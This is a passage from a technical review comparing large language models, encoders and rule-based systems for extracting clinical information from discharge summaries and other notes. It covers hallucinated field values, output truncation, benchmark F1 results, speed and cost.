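Current LLMs can process a whole discharge summary at once, but developers often divide the work. Schwethelm and colleagues split 300,720 summaries at their section headings. They used rules alone for simple sections, such as where the patient went after discharge, and an LLM for complex ones, such as past medical history, with a separate schema for each. Dalmia and colleagues sent the text in non-overlapping batches of 10, 15 or 30 consecutive sentences. They first asked which sentences called for action after discharge, and then what kind. *Structured Transformation of Unstructured Prostate MRI Reports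 Using Large Language Models* divided the questions rather than the text, running each report three times with a different prompt for each group of fields.

A developer must also decide whether the model should label the text in place or list the values it finds. Labelling in place keeps each value tied to its position, but the model has to repeat every word of the note with its label, so the output is longer than the note. A list is much shorter, but it doesn't show where a value came from unless the schema also requires a quotation.

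The model can run on a provider's servers or on the hospital's own. Schwethelm and colleagues used two of Google's hosted Gemini models under an arrangement in which Google retained none of the data. The job cost about €1,895, or less than one cent per summary. The prostate study kept its reports on a local server. Local use keeps patient data in the hospital, but it requires suitable hardware and a model whose weights anyone can download. Han and colleagues needed two to four graphics processors with 48 GB of memory each for their longest outputs.

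### The first broad demonstration

In *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022) gave the first broad demonstration that prompting a model could extract clinical information. They tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had no special clinical training, on five tasks. Four used short passages from clinical notes at Minnesota hospitals, and one used abstracts of clinical trials. Data agreements prohibited sending many existing annotated notes to OpenAI, so the researchers labelled new sets themselves.

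GPT-3 wrote free text without constrained decoding, and a short program called a resolver converted it into labels. For abbreviations, the resolver compared GPT-3's wording with the list of possible answers and chose the one with the longest run of matching characters, so "right atria" could count as "right atrium".

A well-designed prompt simplified the resolver, the code that interprets the model's answers. For drugs and their status, GPT-3's zero-shot answers needed a 32-line resolver. Adding one worked example in the desired format cut that to eight lines. For pronouns, the resolver shrank from 50 lines to a single line that removed a quotation mark.

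The table shows the main results, with drug status and drug details each split into two rows or summarized by one measure:

| Task | Test material | GPT-3 | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand an abbreviation | 18,164 passages | Accuracy 0.86 | 0.71, model trained on hospital notes |
| List the treatments compared in a trial | 20 abstracts | Accuracy 0.85 | 0.35, encoder trained on 4,800 abstracts |
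| Find what a pronoun refers to | 100 passages | Recall 0.75, precision 0.77 | 0.73 and 0.60, model trained on non-clinical text |
| Find the drugs | 105 passages | Recall 0.90, precision 0.92 | 0.73 and 0.67, rule-based method |
| Classify drugs as active, discontinued or neither | 241 drugs from those passages | Accuracy 0.89 | 0.86, language model tuned on 20 passages |
| Link drugs to their doses | 105 other passages | F1 0.80 | 0.67, encoder trained on 10 notes |

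Some of these comparison methods were weak. Always choosing the most common expansion of an abbreviation gave an accuracy of 0.79, better than the trained model in the table. The encoder for drug details learned from only ten annotated notes, which came from a different collection. The results show that prompting can beat an encoder when labels are scarce, but not how prompting compares with a well-trained encoder.

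GPT-3 was slightly worse, however, at linking drugs to their route (such as by mouth) and duration. On the trial abstracts, it did worse than the encoder when the researchers scored individual words, with an F1 of 0.61 against 0.69, although it was much better at listing the treatments. It often included details that the annotation rules left out, such as a dosing schedule. The clinical tests used short passages, so they provide little evidence of how well it would find a fact in a 2,000-word summary.

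### Why the output need not occur in the note

Unlike a span tagger, which can only select words from the note, an LLM can generate any token in its vocabulary at every step, and nothing in ordinary generation requires the resulting value to appear in the note.

This freedom is useful because an LLM could return "bradycardia" for "heart rate was in the 40s" and "apixaban" for the misspelling "apixiban", both of which a rule-based pipeline would probably miss. In their prompt for physical examinations, Schwethelm and colleagues told the model to turn "rapid breathing" into the medical term "tachypnea", and to use normal ranges to work out whether an unlabelled number was, say, a heart rate or a breathing rate.

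The same freedom lets the model write "atrial fibrillation" and "5 mg twice daily". A prompt can tell the model to copy its answers from the note, as Han and colleagues' prompt did, but the model can still generate any token. Their software kept answers whose text did not appear in the sentence and scored them like the rest.

A model can also copy words from the note and attach them to the wrong item. In a sample output from Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-3 gave prednisone, antibiotics and Augmentin a duration of "2 months" each. In the note, "2 months" referred to how long ago the patient had been in hospital and how long she had been losing weight, so checking that the words appeared there would not have caught the error. A supporting quotation has the same weakness. "Discharged on apixaban" is a genuine quotation from the invented note, but it doesn't establish atrial fibrillation.

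### Fields that require an answer

The cause of a wrong value is rarely clear from the value alone. The invented apixaban dose could come from the model's general knowledge of the drug, from an example in the prompt, or from a field that seemed to require a dose. Identifying the cause usually takes an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested the effect of fields that require an answer, though not with clinical notes. It gave 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no text from the replies. When asked in prose how people had reacted, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials. When a JSON form required it to choose a sentiment, it invented one in all 40. Ten of the 13 models did so every time. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, but it refused to fill in the form and wrote prose instead, which a parser would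 reject.

The type of field also made a difference. Usman tested support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for the customer in all 20 trials, but when the form asked for a quotation, it wrote that none was available. A field limited to "yes" and "no" has no room for that explanation.

Agrawal and colleagues saw a related problem in clinical text when they asked GPT-3 for "a bulleted list of discontinued medications, if any". When a passage mentioned two active drugs and no discontinued ones, the model usually listed one or more of the active drugs. The request seems to have prompted an answer even though "if any" allowed for an empty list. If asked for allergies in the invented note, a model with this tendency might return metoprolol, the only drug that caused the patient trouble.

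Some systems have rules that can push a model to fill in a field even when the text doesn't contain the answer. OpenAI requires developers to mark every field in a schema as required, although they can allow "null" as a value. The company warns that trying to fit the schema can cause a model to hallucinate when the input is unrelated to it. A prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, tells the model to enter the first value on the permitted list if it can't find a required value and the schema has no default. In a required diabetes field with "yes" listed before "no", this rule would record diabetes for every patient whose note doesn't mention it.

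### Background knowledge

LLMs learn from large amounts of text, in which apixaban and atrial fibrillation often appear together. When a model fills in the atrial fibrillation field for the invented note, the word "apixaban" probably makes "yes" more likely, even though the drug has other uses. This is a plausible explanation for why a model infers a diagnosis from a drug, but the evidence is indirect.

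In the closest documented case, from Schwethelm and colleagues, a patient's history listed two hip replacements and "Stents x2", and the model returned "Coronary Artery Stents". Stents are tubes that hold a passage open, and doctors also put them in leg arteries, bile ducts and the tubes that drain the kidneys. The reviewing doctors labelled the answer a fabrication because the note didn't give the stents' location. It could equally count as an unsupported inference, since coronary stents are common and the answer may well be true.

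In another example, from the prostate study, some models tried to infer the prostate's dimensions. In both cases, models added details that the text didn't state. The cases don't show what happened inside the models, and neither involved inferring a disease from a drug.

### Relatives' illnesses and prompt examples

A model could also record the father's heart attack as the patient's. This seems most likely when the schema has a field for myocardial infarction but nowhere to put a relative's illness, because the model then has only one place to enter a prominent mention of the condition. Schwethelm and colleagues avoided that design by giving every item in the medical history a field for whether it concerned the patient or the family, and another for which relative.

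This route is plausible, but the available evidence supports it only weakly. After fine-tuning, the best-studied model of Han and colleagues found 92% of the findings that annotators had assigned to the patient but only 41% of those assigned to someone or something else. The latter were much rarer in the data, and a missed label doesn't necessarily mean that the model attributed the finding to the patient. *ClinicalBench* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which a separate classifier for assertion status, not an LLM extracting values, labelled a patient's own atrial fibrillation as family history.

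Examples in the prompt may also lead the model to invent findings, because it predicts its answer from both the examples and the note. If a worked example contains "apixaban 5 mg twice daily", the model could repeat that dose for a patient whose own note gives none. This too is plausible but not documented.

Examples in the prompt can also affect which labels a model uses. Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-3 to classify drugs as active, discontinued or neither, and found that it rarely answered "neither" unless the example included that label. Whether the example's labels were correct mattered less. In one sample, GPT-3 classified three drugs correctly after an example with wrong labels, but called all three discontinued after an example with correct ones. The second example contained no discontinued drugs, so GPT-3 hadn't copied the label from it.

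### Lost context and truncated output

Splitting a note into pieces for an LLM, as for an encoder model, can separate a heading from the list below it. Dalmia and colleagues grouped sentences to keep such context together, but their batches didn't overlap, so a drug could still end up in a different batch from the heading "Medications stopped".

There is some evidence that missing labels cause errors. *Extracting Multifaceted Characteristics of Patients With Chronic Disease Comorbidity* traced wrong values for alcohol use to records that lacked the prefix "drinking status:", and found a similar problem with exercise. Those labels were missing from the records themselves, but it is reasonable to infer that cutting a label off by chunking would have the same effect, since the model would receive the same incomplete text.

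Limits on output length cause a different, documented error. If the model reaches the maximum number of tokens set by developers, its JSON output stops partway through. Han and colleagues used software that kept the complete entries from a truncated list and discarded the rest. When they raised the limit, the same trained models found more of the entities. Truncation causes omissions, and a later step can turn an omission into a false statement.

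The risk depends on how software treats a field missing from the output. *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes a missing field from one containing "null", which explicitly records that there is no value. OpenAI's system marks a truncated response as incomplete, but the developer's program has to check for that mark. Suppose the output for the invented note stops after the pulmonary embolism field, and a program repairs the JSON and fills in each missing diagnosis with "no". The database would then record that the patient did not have bradycardia, although the note gives it as the reason for stopping metoprolol.

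## Comparisons on annotated research corpora

Researchers have compared encoders with LLMs on research corpora, which are fixed sets of labelled notes such as those from the i2b2 and n2c2 competitions. On most of these corpora, an encoder trained for the task beats an LLM that works from a prompt alone. When researchers fine-tune the LLM as well, it usually beats the encoder. The margin depends on the amount of training data, the size of the encoder, and sometimes the length limit on the LLM's answer.

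### Fine-tuned LLMs against encoders

Hu and colleagues collected 1,588 notes from four sources: 1,342 from UT Physicians, a Texas medical group; 146 from MTSamples, a public collection of sample medical reports; 50 from MIMIC-III, the intensive care records of a Boston hospital; and 50 from the 2010 i2b2 competition. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 models, which have between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and compared them with two encoders of the BERT family. One encoder found the entities, and the other linked them to details such as negation, severity or dose. They trained the models on notes from every source except i2b2, which they used only to test how well the models worked on unfamiliar notes.

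The table gives F1 under exact matching for the largest LLaMA 3 model. Each test set had 50 notes, except MIMIC-III, which had 25.

| Source | Training notes | Entities, LLaMA | Entities, BERT | Details, LLaMA | Details, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.932 | 0.921 | 0.937 | 0.898 |
| MTSamples | 96 | 0.876 | 0.833 | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.858 | 0.808 |
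| i2b2 | 0 | 0.872 | 0.798 | 0.744 | 0.703 |

When there were plenty of training notes from the same source, the LLM led by only one point on entities, a small margin given the quality of the labels. While the annotators were being trained, their F1 against their supervising annotator ranged from 0.754 to 0.825, and the finished corpus had an estimated annotation error rate of 7.5%.

The seven-point lead on i2b2 is larger, but about half of it comes from differences in identifying exactly where a phrase begins and ends. Under relaxed matching, the scores were 0.932 and 0.896, a gap of 3.6 points. For a registry that only needs to know whether a patient had a pulmonary embolism, the smaller gap is probably more relevant. The i2b2 notes were also less unfamiliar than the study design suggests, because some came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which is also the source of MIMIC-III.

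BERT's main weakness on details was precision. In the i2b2 notes, it found slightly more of the true links than the LLM did (recall 0.766 against 0.727), but it also proposed more false ones (precision 0.649 against 0.761).

These encoders were far smaller than the LLMs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model type from the effect of size. *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by including GatorTron, a clinical encoder that has a version with 9 billion parameters. The study also gives GatorTron a question, such as which drugs the text mentions, and has it mark where each answer starts and ends instead of tagging every token.

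On the 2010 i2b2 corpus of discharge summaries and progress notes, this large encoder had an entity F1 of 0.895 under exact matching, compared with 0.890 for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and 0.869 for an ordinary BERT (340 million). On the 2018 n2c2 discharge summaries, the large encoder scored 0.899 and Llama 0.904. The two types of model therefore find entities about equally well at equal size, and some of the gap that Hu and colleagues measured is probably due to the small size of their encoders.

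The LLMs had a clearer lead in linking entities. Across four corpora, the best LLM averaged 0.898, compared with 0.866 for the large encoder. Most of that difference came from radiology reports, where the LLM scored 0.851 and the encoder 0.755. On the n2c2 discharge summaries, the scores were 0.967 and 0.961.

Peng and colleagues also tested how many labels an LLM needs for a new corpus, by training models on three corpora and trying them on a fourth. With no examples from the new corpus, the best model's average F1 for entities was 0.36. Five labelled examples raised it to 0.74 and 20 raised it to 0.78. With about a fifth of the new corpus's training data, the models came within 0.005 of the score they reached with all of it. Needing fewer labels may matter more to a hospital than a point or two of F1, because labelling accounts for much of the cost.

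Han and colleagues used a harder test, a corpus of Japanese case reports with 113 categories, including separate labels for findings in the patient and in other people. The 433 test sentences averaged about 30 entities each. Two fine-tuned Japanese encoders had relaxed F1 scores of 0.836 and 0.841. All eight fine-tuned LLMs with at least 13 billion parameters scored higher, from 0.882 to 0.914. A model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 0.833, just below the encoders.

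Llama 3.3, the highest scorer, led one of the encoders by an estimated 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.054 to 0.113). The test sentences came from only 36 documents, but this lead is too large to be explained by which documents were in the test. The difference between LLM and encoder varied by category. The LLM for which the researchers give detailed results scored 0.95 on negated findings in the patient, against 0.94 for the encoder, but it scored 0.67 on phrases describing an increase in some quantity, against 0.81 for the encoder.

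Training an LLM on medical text before fine-tuning made little difference in either study. Han and colleagues compared three medical models with general ones of the same size, and after fine-tuning the average scores in each pair differed by less than one point. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 further on more than 100 billion words of clinical text, and its average entity F1 rose from 0.896 to 0.898.

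### Prompting without fine-tuning

Without fine-tuning, the LLMs did very badly on the Japanese corpus. The best, Google's MedGemma with 27 billion parameters, had a relaxed F1 of 0.337. It found only 27% of the entities, and fewer than half of those it returned were correct. Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS scored 0.300 and 0.265.

This is partly because the prompt listed 109 labels, such as "judge-Suspicious-patient", without defining any of them. A fine-tuned model learns what the labels cover from its training examples, whereas a prompted model has to guess. The result is good evidence that prompting fails with a large, unfamiliar labelling scheme, but weaker evidence about how prompting would perform on a registry form with a few well-defined questions.

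The gap was much smaller in a Portuguese-language study that used 12 broad categories, such as disorders, procedures and drugs. De Almeida, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical named entity recognition in the Portuguese language*, used 1,000 Brazilian notes of several kinds, including discharge summaries. They trained encoders on 60% of the notes, held back 20% for testing, and gave each LLM a prompt with one worked example. The best encoder, a recent multilingual model called mmBERT, had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.765, compared with 0.691 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

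The scoring may have favoured the encoder. An encoder gives each label a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the label counts. The researchers reported the highest F1 that any single cut-off could produce, apparently on the test notes themselves. A hospital would have to choose the cut-off in advance, and an LLM that writes out its answers has no such setting to adjust.

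They also divided the notes so that rare categories appeared in similar proportions in the training and test sets. With an ordinary random division, mmBERT's average F1 fell to 0.690, almost exactly GPT-5's score. GPT-5 has no score for the random division, so this doesn't establish a tie, but the change lowered mmBERT's score by about as much as its lead over GPT-5.

*Understanding Tradeoffs in Clinical Text Extraction* (2026) is the only one of these comparisons to use summaries from MIMIC-IV. It compares BioClinicalBERT, an encoder fine-tuned on 276 summaries, with prompted LLMs on 89 test summaries. The task was to list each patient's diagnoses, procedures and medicines. The encoder's exact-match F1 was 0.201, compared with 0.125 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Under a looser "fuzzy" rule, the scores were 0.608 and 0.236.

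These figures are a poor measure of how well either model extracted information from the summaries. The reference standard came from the hospital's coding and prescription tables, not from a reading of the notes, so a condition could be in the tables but not in the summary, or the other way round. The encoder also chose from a fixed list of the tables' own terms, while the LLM answered in free text and lost credit whenever its wording differed.

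The fuzzy rule doesn't solve this problem, because it compares spelling:

- Similarity = 100 × (1 − number of single-character edits / length of the longer term)

A similarity score of at least 60 counts as a match. "Hypotension" (low blood pressure) and "hypertension" (high blood pressure) differ by two edits, so their similarity is 83 and confusing them counts as a match. "Hypertension" and "essential (primary) hypertension" have a similarity of only 38, so a reasonable answer is marked wrong.

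The encoder's jump from 0.201 to 0.608 is suspicious for the same reason. It picked from the list of reference terms, so a correct choice would normally have matched exactly. A match that was only fuzzy means it picked a different term with similar spelling. Some of those terms may be near-synonyms, but others could be wrong. On a separate set of summaries, another LLM judged whether GPT-4o-mini's answers meant the same as the reference, which gave an F1 of 0.447. The researchers didn't run this check on the encoder because of the cost, so the two models can't be compared by meaning.

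In one small study, GPT-4o outperformed the encoders, the opposite of the usual pattern. Baroian (2025), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?*, used a corpus of 1,250 posts from an online forum in which patients reviewed two drugs. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.831 with a short prompt and a few small examples, and 0.787 with a longer prompt and full examples. Fine-tuning it on 100 examples, using the longer prompt, raised its F1 to 0.871. The best encoder scored 0.645.

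This result is not a reliable guide to performance on discharge summaries, because the posts are in patients' everyday language, which is very different. The basic BERT model also scored about six points lower than in an earlier study of the same corpus, and Baroian acknowledges that such discrepancies raise doubts about the results. The comparison between the two ways of using GPT-4o is somewhat more reliable, and its finding that fine-tuning helps is consistent with the other studies.

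### Follow-up actions in discharge notes

To build the *CLIP* corpus, Mullenbach, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2021) had four physicians and a resident label 718 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, marking each sentence that called for action after discharge. Finding these sentences matters directly to the doctor who receives the summary. Two physicians independently labelled 13 of the notes, and their agreement on whether a sentence called for action had an F1 of 0.930.

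Dalmia and colleagues tested five LLMs on the corpus's 100 test notes. They included definitions and examples in the prompts but did not fine-tune the models. They compared the results with the scores that Mullenbach and colleagues had published for encoders trained on 518 notes. The best of those encoders received two sentences of context on either side of the one it was classifying. The table shows F1 for that encoder and for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the highest average of the LLMs.

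| Type of action | Encoder | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 0.887 | 0.812 |
| Instructions to the patient | 0.841 | 0.771 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.745 | 0.733 |
| Medication | 0.668 | 0.405 |
| Imaging | 0.566 | 0.525 |
| Procedures | 0.548 | 0.491 |
| Other | 0.365 | 0.250 |
| Reported macro-average | 0.668 | 0.570 |

The encoder scored higher than GPT-5.2 in every category, with by far the largest gap on medication. Google's Gemini 3 Flash narrowly beat the encoder on laboratory tests, scoring 0.754, but no LLM beat the encoder in any other category. MedGemma, the only medical model among the five, came last with a macro-average of 0.385.

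Dalmia and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LLMs are better at the simpler task of deciding whether a sentence calls for any action at all, but the scores they compare, a macro F1 of 0.895 for GPT-5.2 and 0.668 for the encoder, measure different things. GPT-5.2's score is the average of its F1 on sentences that call for action and its F1 on those that don't. A high F1 on the second group is easy to get, because almost 89% of sentences call for no action. The encoder's score is its average F1 over the seven types of action, as the definition in Mullenbach and colleagues shows.

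Both papers also report F1 for the actionable sentences alone, and on that measure the encoder wins by 0.866 to 0.813. It is possible to estimate what the encoder would have scored on GPT-5.2's measure. Suppose that its precision and recall were both 0.866. Of the 1,771 actionable sentences in the test set, it would find 1,534 and miss 237, and it would wrongly flag another 237. That leaves 13,583 sentences correctly marked as needing no action:

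- F1 for sentences without an action = 2 × 13,583 / (2 × 13,583 + 237 + 237) = 0.983
- Macro F1 = (0.866 + 0.983) / 2 = 0.92

The estimate barely changes if precision and recall differ somewhat. The encoder therefore seems to perform better on both tasks, and both models score below the physicians' agreement of 0.930.

#### The disputed labels

Some of Dalmia and colleagues' examples of conflicts between the LLMs' answers and the labelling rules are convincing. In the corpus, every sentence under the heading "Discharge instructions" is automatically labelled as an instruction to the patient. One such sentence told a patient to stop taking Lasix, a brand of furosemide. Sentences like this often have no medication label in the reference standard, so when a model sensibly adds one, it counts as a false positive.

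Another example is weaker evidence of inconsistent labelling. In one patient's list of discharge medicines, the annotators marked two antibiotics as needing follow-up but not aspirin, enalapril or several other drugs. Under the rules in Mullenbach and colleagues, a new drug with an end date, such as an antibiotic, counts as an action because someone may need to check that the patient finishes it. A simple addition to the list doesn't count. A different label in the same note is harder to defend, because the annotators marked a sentence about antibiotics that the patient had stopped or continued in hospital, although it contained no instruction for after discharge.

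In a third case, the annotators were probably right and the models wrong. The LLMs often missed a sentence recording that doctors had started warfarin, an anticoagulant, with a target range for a clotting test. The sentence is in the past tense, but it implies future work because patients on warfarin need regular blood tests, and omitting it could be dangerous.

The paper doesn't count the errors in each group, so it is unclear how much the LLMs' scores would rise with better labels. The encoder learned the conventions from hundreds of labelled notes, which gave it an advantage that is partly specific to this reference standard. But a hospital with its own rules about what counts as a follow-up action would want a model to learn those too.

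### Output limits and JSON constraints

An LLM has to write out each entity it finds, so a limit on the length of its answer can determine which type of model scores higher.

Han and colleagues ran the same fine-tuned LLMs with output limits of 900 and 4,096 tokens, or 900 and 2,600 for two models that couldn't handle more. The eight larger LLMs had relaxed F1 scores of 0.817 to 0.830 at 900 tokens, below both encoders, but outperformed both at the higher limits, with scores of 0.882 to 0.914.

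About a fifth of the test sentences reached the 900-token limit, and they contained about half of all the entities. On these sentences, Med42, a 70-billion-parameter model, found 58% of the entities and the encoder found 80%. On the rest, Med42 found 94% and the encoder 85%. A researcher who tested only the lower limit would have concluded that encoders were better at the task.

Constrained decoding, which forces the output to be valid JSON, had little effect on accuracy. In tests without fine-tuning, it changed relaxed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 for seven of the nine LLMs. Several of the models already produced readable JSON for every sentence without it, so it had little to correct.

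The exceptions were two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the constraint applied to the whole response, they could not do this, and the relaxed F1 of one, LLM-jp-4, fell from 0.150 to zero. Applying the constraint only to the final answer raised it to 0.172, although the model also had extra tokens in that test. In a preliminary run, the constraint had allowed optional spaces between the parts of the JSON, and on 334 of the 433 sentences LLM-jp-4 wrote only blank space until it reached the output limit. Checking for such failures can help show whether a reasoning model's low score under constrained decoding comes from the constraint or from the model itself.

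### Speed and cost

Hu and colleagues timed their models on Nvidia A100 graphics processors. BERT took 1.6 seconds for an average i2b2 note. The smallest LLaMA 3 model took 6.7 seconds, and the largest took 35.7 seconds and needed two processors instead of one. They report that BERT ran 5 to 28 times faster overall, though their timings for individual sources give ratios from about 4 to 52.

Half a minute may be acceptable for a single patient, but at the i2b2 timings, a million notes of similar length would take about 19 days with BERT and 413 days with the largest LLaMA model on one pair of processors. The LLaMA models were slower partly because the study had them copy out each sentence with labels inserted instead of just listing the values.

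Training time doesn't follow the same pattern. Fine-tuning took 39 hours of processor time for the smallest LLaMA 3 model, 97 for BERT and 274 for the largest LLaMA 3 model. BERT took longer than the smallest LLaMA 3 model because the researchers put it through the training data 20 times and the LLaMA models only twice. Hu and colleagues recommend BERT for a hospital that already has plenty of labelled notes, and an LLM for one that doesn't.

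Peng and colleagues report a much smaller difference in speed between models of similar size, with the large encoder taking 25 milliseconds per note and an LLM taking 32. Those times are hard to reconcile with the several seconds per note that Hu and colleagues measured for an LLM with the same number of parameters. The two sets of measurements may not cover the same amount of text or output.

The running time and price of a hosted model depend heavily on how much reasoning the user requests. In the Portuguese study, raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to medium increased F1 from 0.660 to 0.691, but it also increased the time per note from 18 to 116 seconds. de Almeida and colleagues put the price per thousand notes at $9.57 for the minimal setting and $84.01 for the medium one. They abandoned the high setting because it was too slow and expensive. The best encoder scored higher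 than GPT-5, and the encoders ran on a single consumer graphics card.

### The results side by side

Scores in this table can be compared within a row, subject to the problems described above, but not across rows, because the categories, matching rules and languages differ.

| Study | Corpus and task | Best encoder F1 | Prompted LLM F1 | Fine-tuned LLM F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | UT Physicians, 50 notes; entities, exact | BERT, 0.921 | Not tested | LLaMA 3 70B, 0.932 |
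| Hu and colleagues | i2b2, 50 notes; entities, exact | BERT, 0.798 | Not tested | LLaMA 3 70B, 0.872 |
| Peng and colleagues | 2010 i2b2, 871 notes in all; entities, exact | GatorTron, 0.895 | Not tested | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.890 |
| Han and colleagues | Japanese case reports, 433 sentences; 113 categories, relaxed | NICT-BERT, 0.841 | MedGemma, 0.337 | Llama 3.3 70B, 0.914 |
| Dalmia and colleagues | CLIP, 100 notes; any action | BERT, 0.866 | GPT-5.2, 0.813 | Not tested |
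| Dalmia and colleagues | CLIP, 100 notes; seven types of action | BERT, 0.668 | GPT-5.2, 0.570 | Not tested |
| de Almeida and colleagues | Portuguese notes, about 200; 12 categories | mmBERT, 0.765 | GPT-5, 0.691 | Not tested |
| *Understanding Tradeoffs in Clinical Text Extraction* | MIMIC-IV, 89 summaries; terms from coding tables, exact | BioClinicalBERT, 0.201 | GPT-4o-mini, 0.125 | Not tested |
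| Baroian | Patients' forum posts, about 250; entities | RoBERTa, 0.645 | GPT-4o, 0.831 | GPT-4o, 0.871 |

Only two of the studies tested the same LLM or group of LLMs both with and without fine-tuning, and neither used hospital notes. The newest hosted model in the table, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so the prompted scores do not indicate how well the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

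### Local wording, training data and clinical harm

Much of this evidence comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, which supplied all the notes in MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and CLIP and some of those in the i2b2 corpus.

Accuracy can fall considerably when a model is tested on notes from another institution. Hu and colleagues trained BERT and a LLaMA model on only the 25 MIMIC-III training notes. On other MIMIC-III notes, their entity F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.818 for BERT and 0.819 for the LLaMA model. On notes from UT Physicians, BERT's score fell to 0.661, while the LLaMA model's fell less, to 0.761. Case reports, such as those in the Japanese corpus, differ even more from routine records because they are written for publication.

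A model may also have been trained on a public corpus, in which case the test partly measures memory. De Almeida and colleagues raise this possibility for mmBERT, their best model. The Portuguese corpus was already public when mmBERT was released, and mmBERT beat an older clinical encoder on it by almost seven points. On a private set of 500 breast cancer notes, the two encoders scored almost the same (0.772 and 0.773). This pattern is consistent with memorization, but the private notes also involved different categories, and the researchers didn't examine the training data.

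The same doubt applies to other corpora. MTSamples is freely available online, so LLaMA may have been trained on its reports. Encoders can also benefit from earlier exposure to the test text. BioClinicalBERT was trained on the text of MIMIC-III notes, and Hu and colleagues then tested it on notes from that collection. The earlier training did not include their labels, but it would have exposed the model to the notes' wording.

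Finally, F1 does not reflect how much an error could harm a patient. On CLIP, missing a sentence about warfarin monitoring lowers a model's score no more than missing a routine piece of advice. Weighting errors differently can change which model is preferable. GPT-5.2 had a better average than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude found 67% of the medication actions in those notes and GPT-5.2 found 39%, so Claude would be the safer of the two for catching drug changes.

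## Hospital studies that ran older tools on the same records

A hospital usually wants a few facts from its own notes rather than the labels someone else designed for a research corpus. Several groups have tested LLMs on such tasks alongside rules, encoders or both, and no method always performed best. LLMs led most clearly where doctors worded the same fact in many different ways. Rules remained competitive where the wording was regular or a condition was too rare to train on, and encoders did well when they had hundreds of labelled examples. The differences in performance also depended on how much work the researchers put into each system.

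### Smoking history

Researchers have long used smoking status to test extraction tools. HITEx extracted it in 2006, and *Lightweight open-source large language models versus cTAKES for information extraction* (Dávila-García, Schuelke and Wilcox, 2026) used it to compare small open LLMs with cTAKES on discharge summaries. Two 2025 studies looked for several details of a patient's smoking history and got opposite results when comparing LLMs with encoders.

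In *Leveraging large language models to extract smoking history from clinical notes*, Luo, Graber-Naidich and colleagues (2025) used 1,683 hand-labelled notes from 518 patients at the Stanford and Sutter health systems. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with BERT-family encoders. The LLMs were more than 96% accurate across seven smoking variables and outperformed the encoders. Accuracy in an external test was 97.5% to 98.8%.

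*SmokeBERT* (Aberle, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trained a clinical encoder on about 2,900 sentences that mentioned smoking, to extract six quantities, including years since quitting and pack-years (packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking). On the sentences held back for testing, the encoder's F1 was 0.97, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for a rule-based program and an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. On an external set of 3,191 sentences, the encoder's F1 fell to 0.86, and the other two systems' scores fell to between 0.72 and 0.79.

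Both results can be right. Luo and colleagues tested large hosted models, while Aberle and colleagues tested one that a hospital could run itself. One study used whole notes, where a system has to find the smoking history before interpreting it and the text may exceed an encoder's length limit. The other avoided both problems by using single sentences that someone had already selected. The studies also used different scores, and empty fields can inflate accuracy.

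### Labelled examples and rare conditions

A French study shows more directly how an encoder's performance depends on its training examples. In *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records*, Dong, Delange and colleagues (2026) used records of 5,398 patients at Rennes University Hospital, originally collected for bladder cancer research. The documents included discharge summaries, nursing notes and imaging reports. Two medical specialists labelled 12,119 sentences for six conditions, marking each as present, absent or unknown, with "former" as an extra option for smoking.

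The researchers tested three extractors on the same sentences: CamemBERT, a French BERT-family model that they trained separately for each condition; a set of rules based on keywords from medical experts; and Mixtral 8x7B, an open LLM from 2023, with a prompt containing examples and counter-examples. They divided the sentences into three parts, trained CamemBERT on two and tested all three systems on the other, then repeated this so that each part was used once for testing.

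They also labelled the sentences in two rounds, first 991 and then another 11,128. The table shows CamemBERT's average F1 for finding sentences in which the condition was present.

| Condition | "Present" sentences after round one | F1 | "Present" sentences after round two | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family history of cancer | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0.55 |
| COPD | 22 | 0 | 388 | 0.99 |
| Heart failure | 46 | 0.24 | 229 | 0.90 |
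| Current smoking | 75 | 0.78 | 721 | 0.93 |
| Hypertension | 217 | 0.94 | 1,401 | 0.98 |
| Diabetes | 279 | 0.89 | 536 | 0.98 |

CamemBERT was nearly useless when trained on a few dozen examples and very good with a few hundred, but the labels also changed in between. Agreement between the two specialists on heart failure was only 57% at first, so they clarified the ambiguous terms and corrected the affected labels before retraining.

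Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, found a similar pattern in Dutch primary care notes from 2,000 patients with chest infections. Their encoders needed at least 800 labelled notes to perform adequately. The encoders did better on common symptoms such as fever than on chills and confusion, which doctors had recorded in fewer than 5% of the notes.

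In Rennes, CamemBERT scored highest on the conditions with many examples, such as smoking and heart failure, and Mixtral's results were intermediate overall. But the rules scored higher than CamemBERT on family history of cancer, with an F1 of 0.94 against 0.73, averaged over the status labels.

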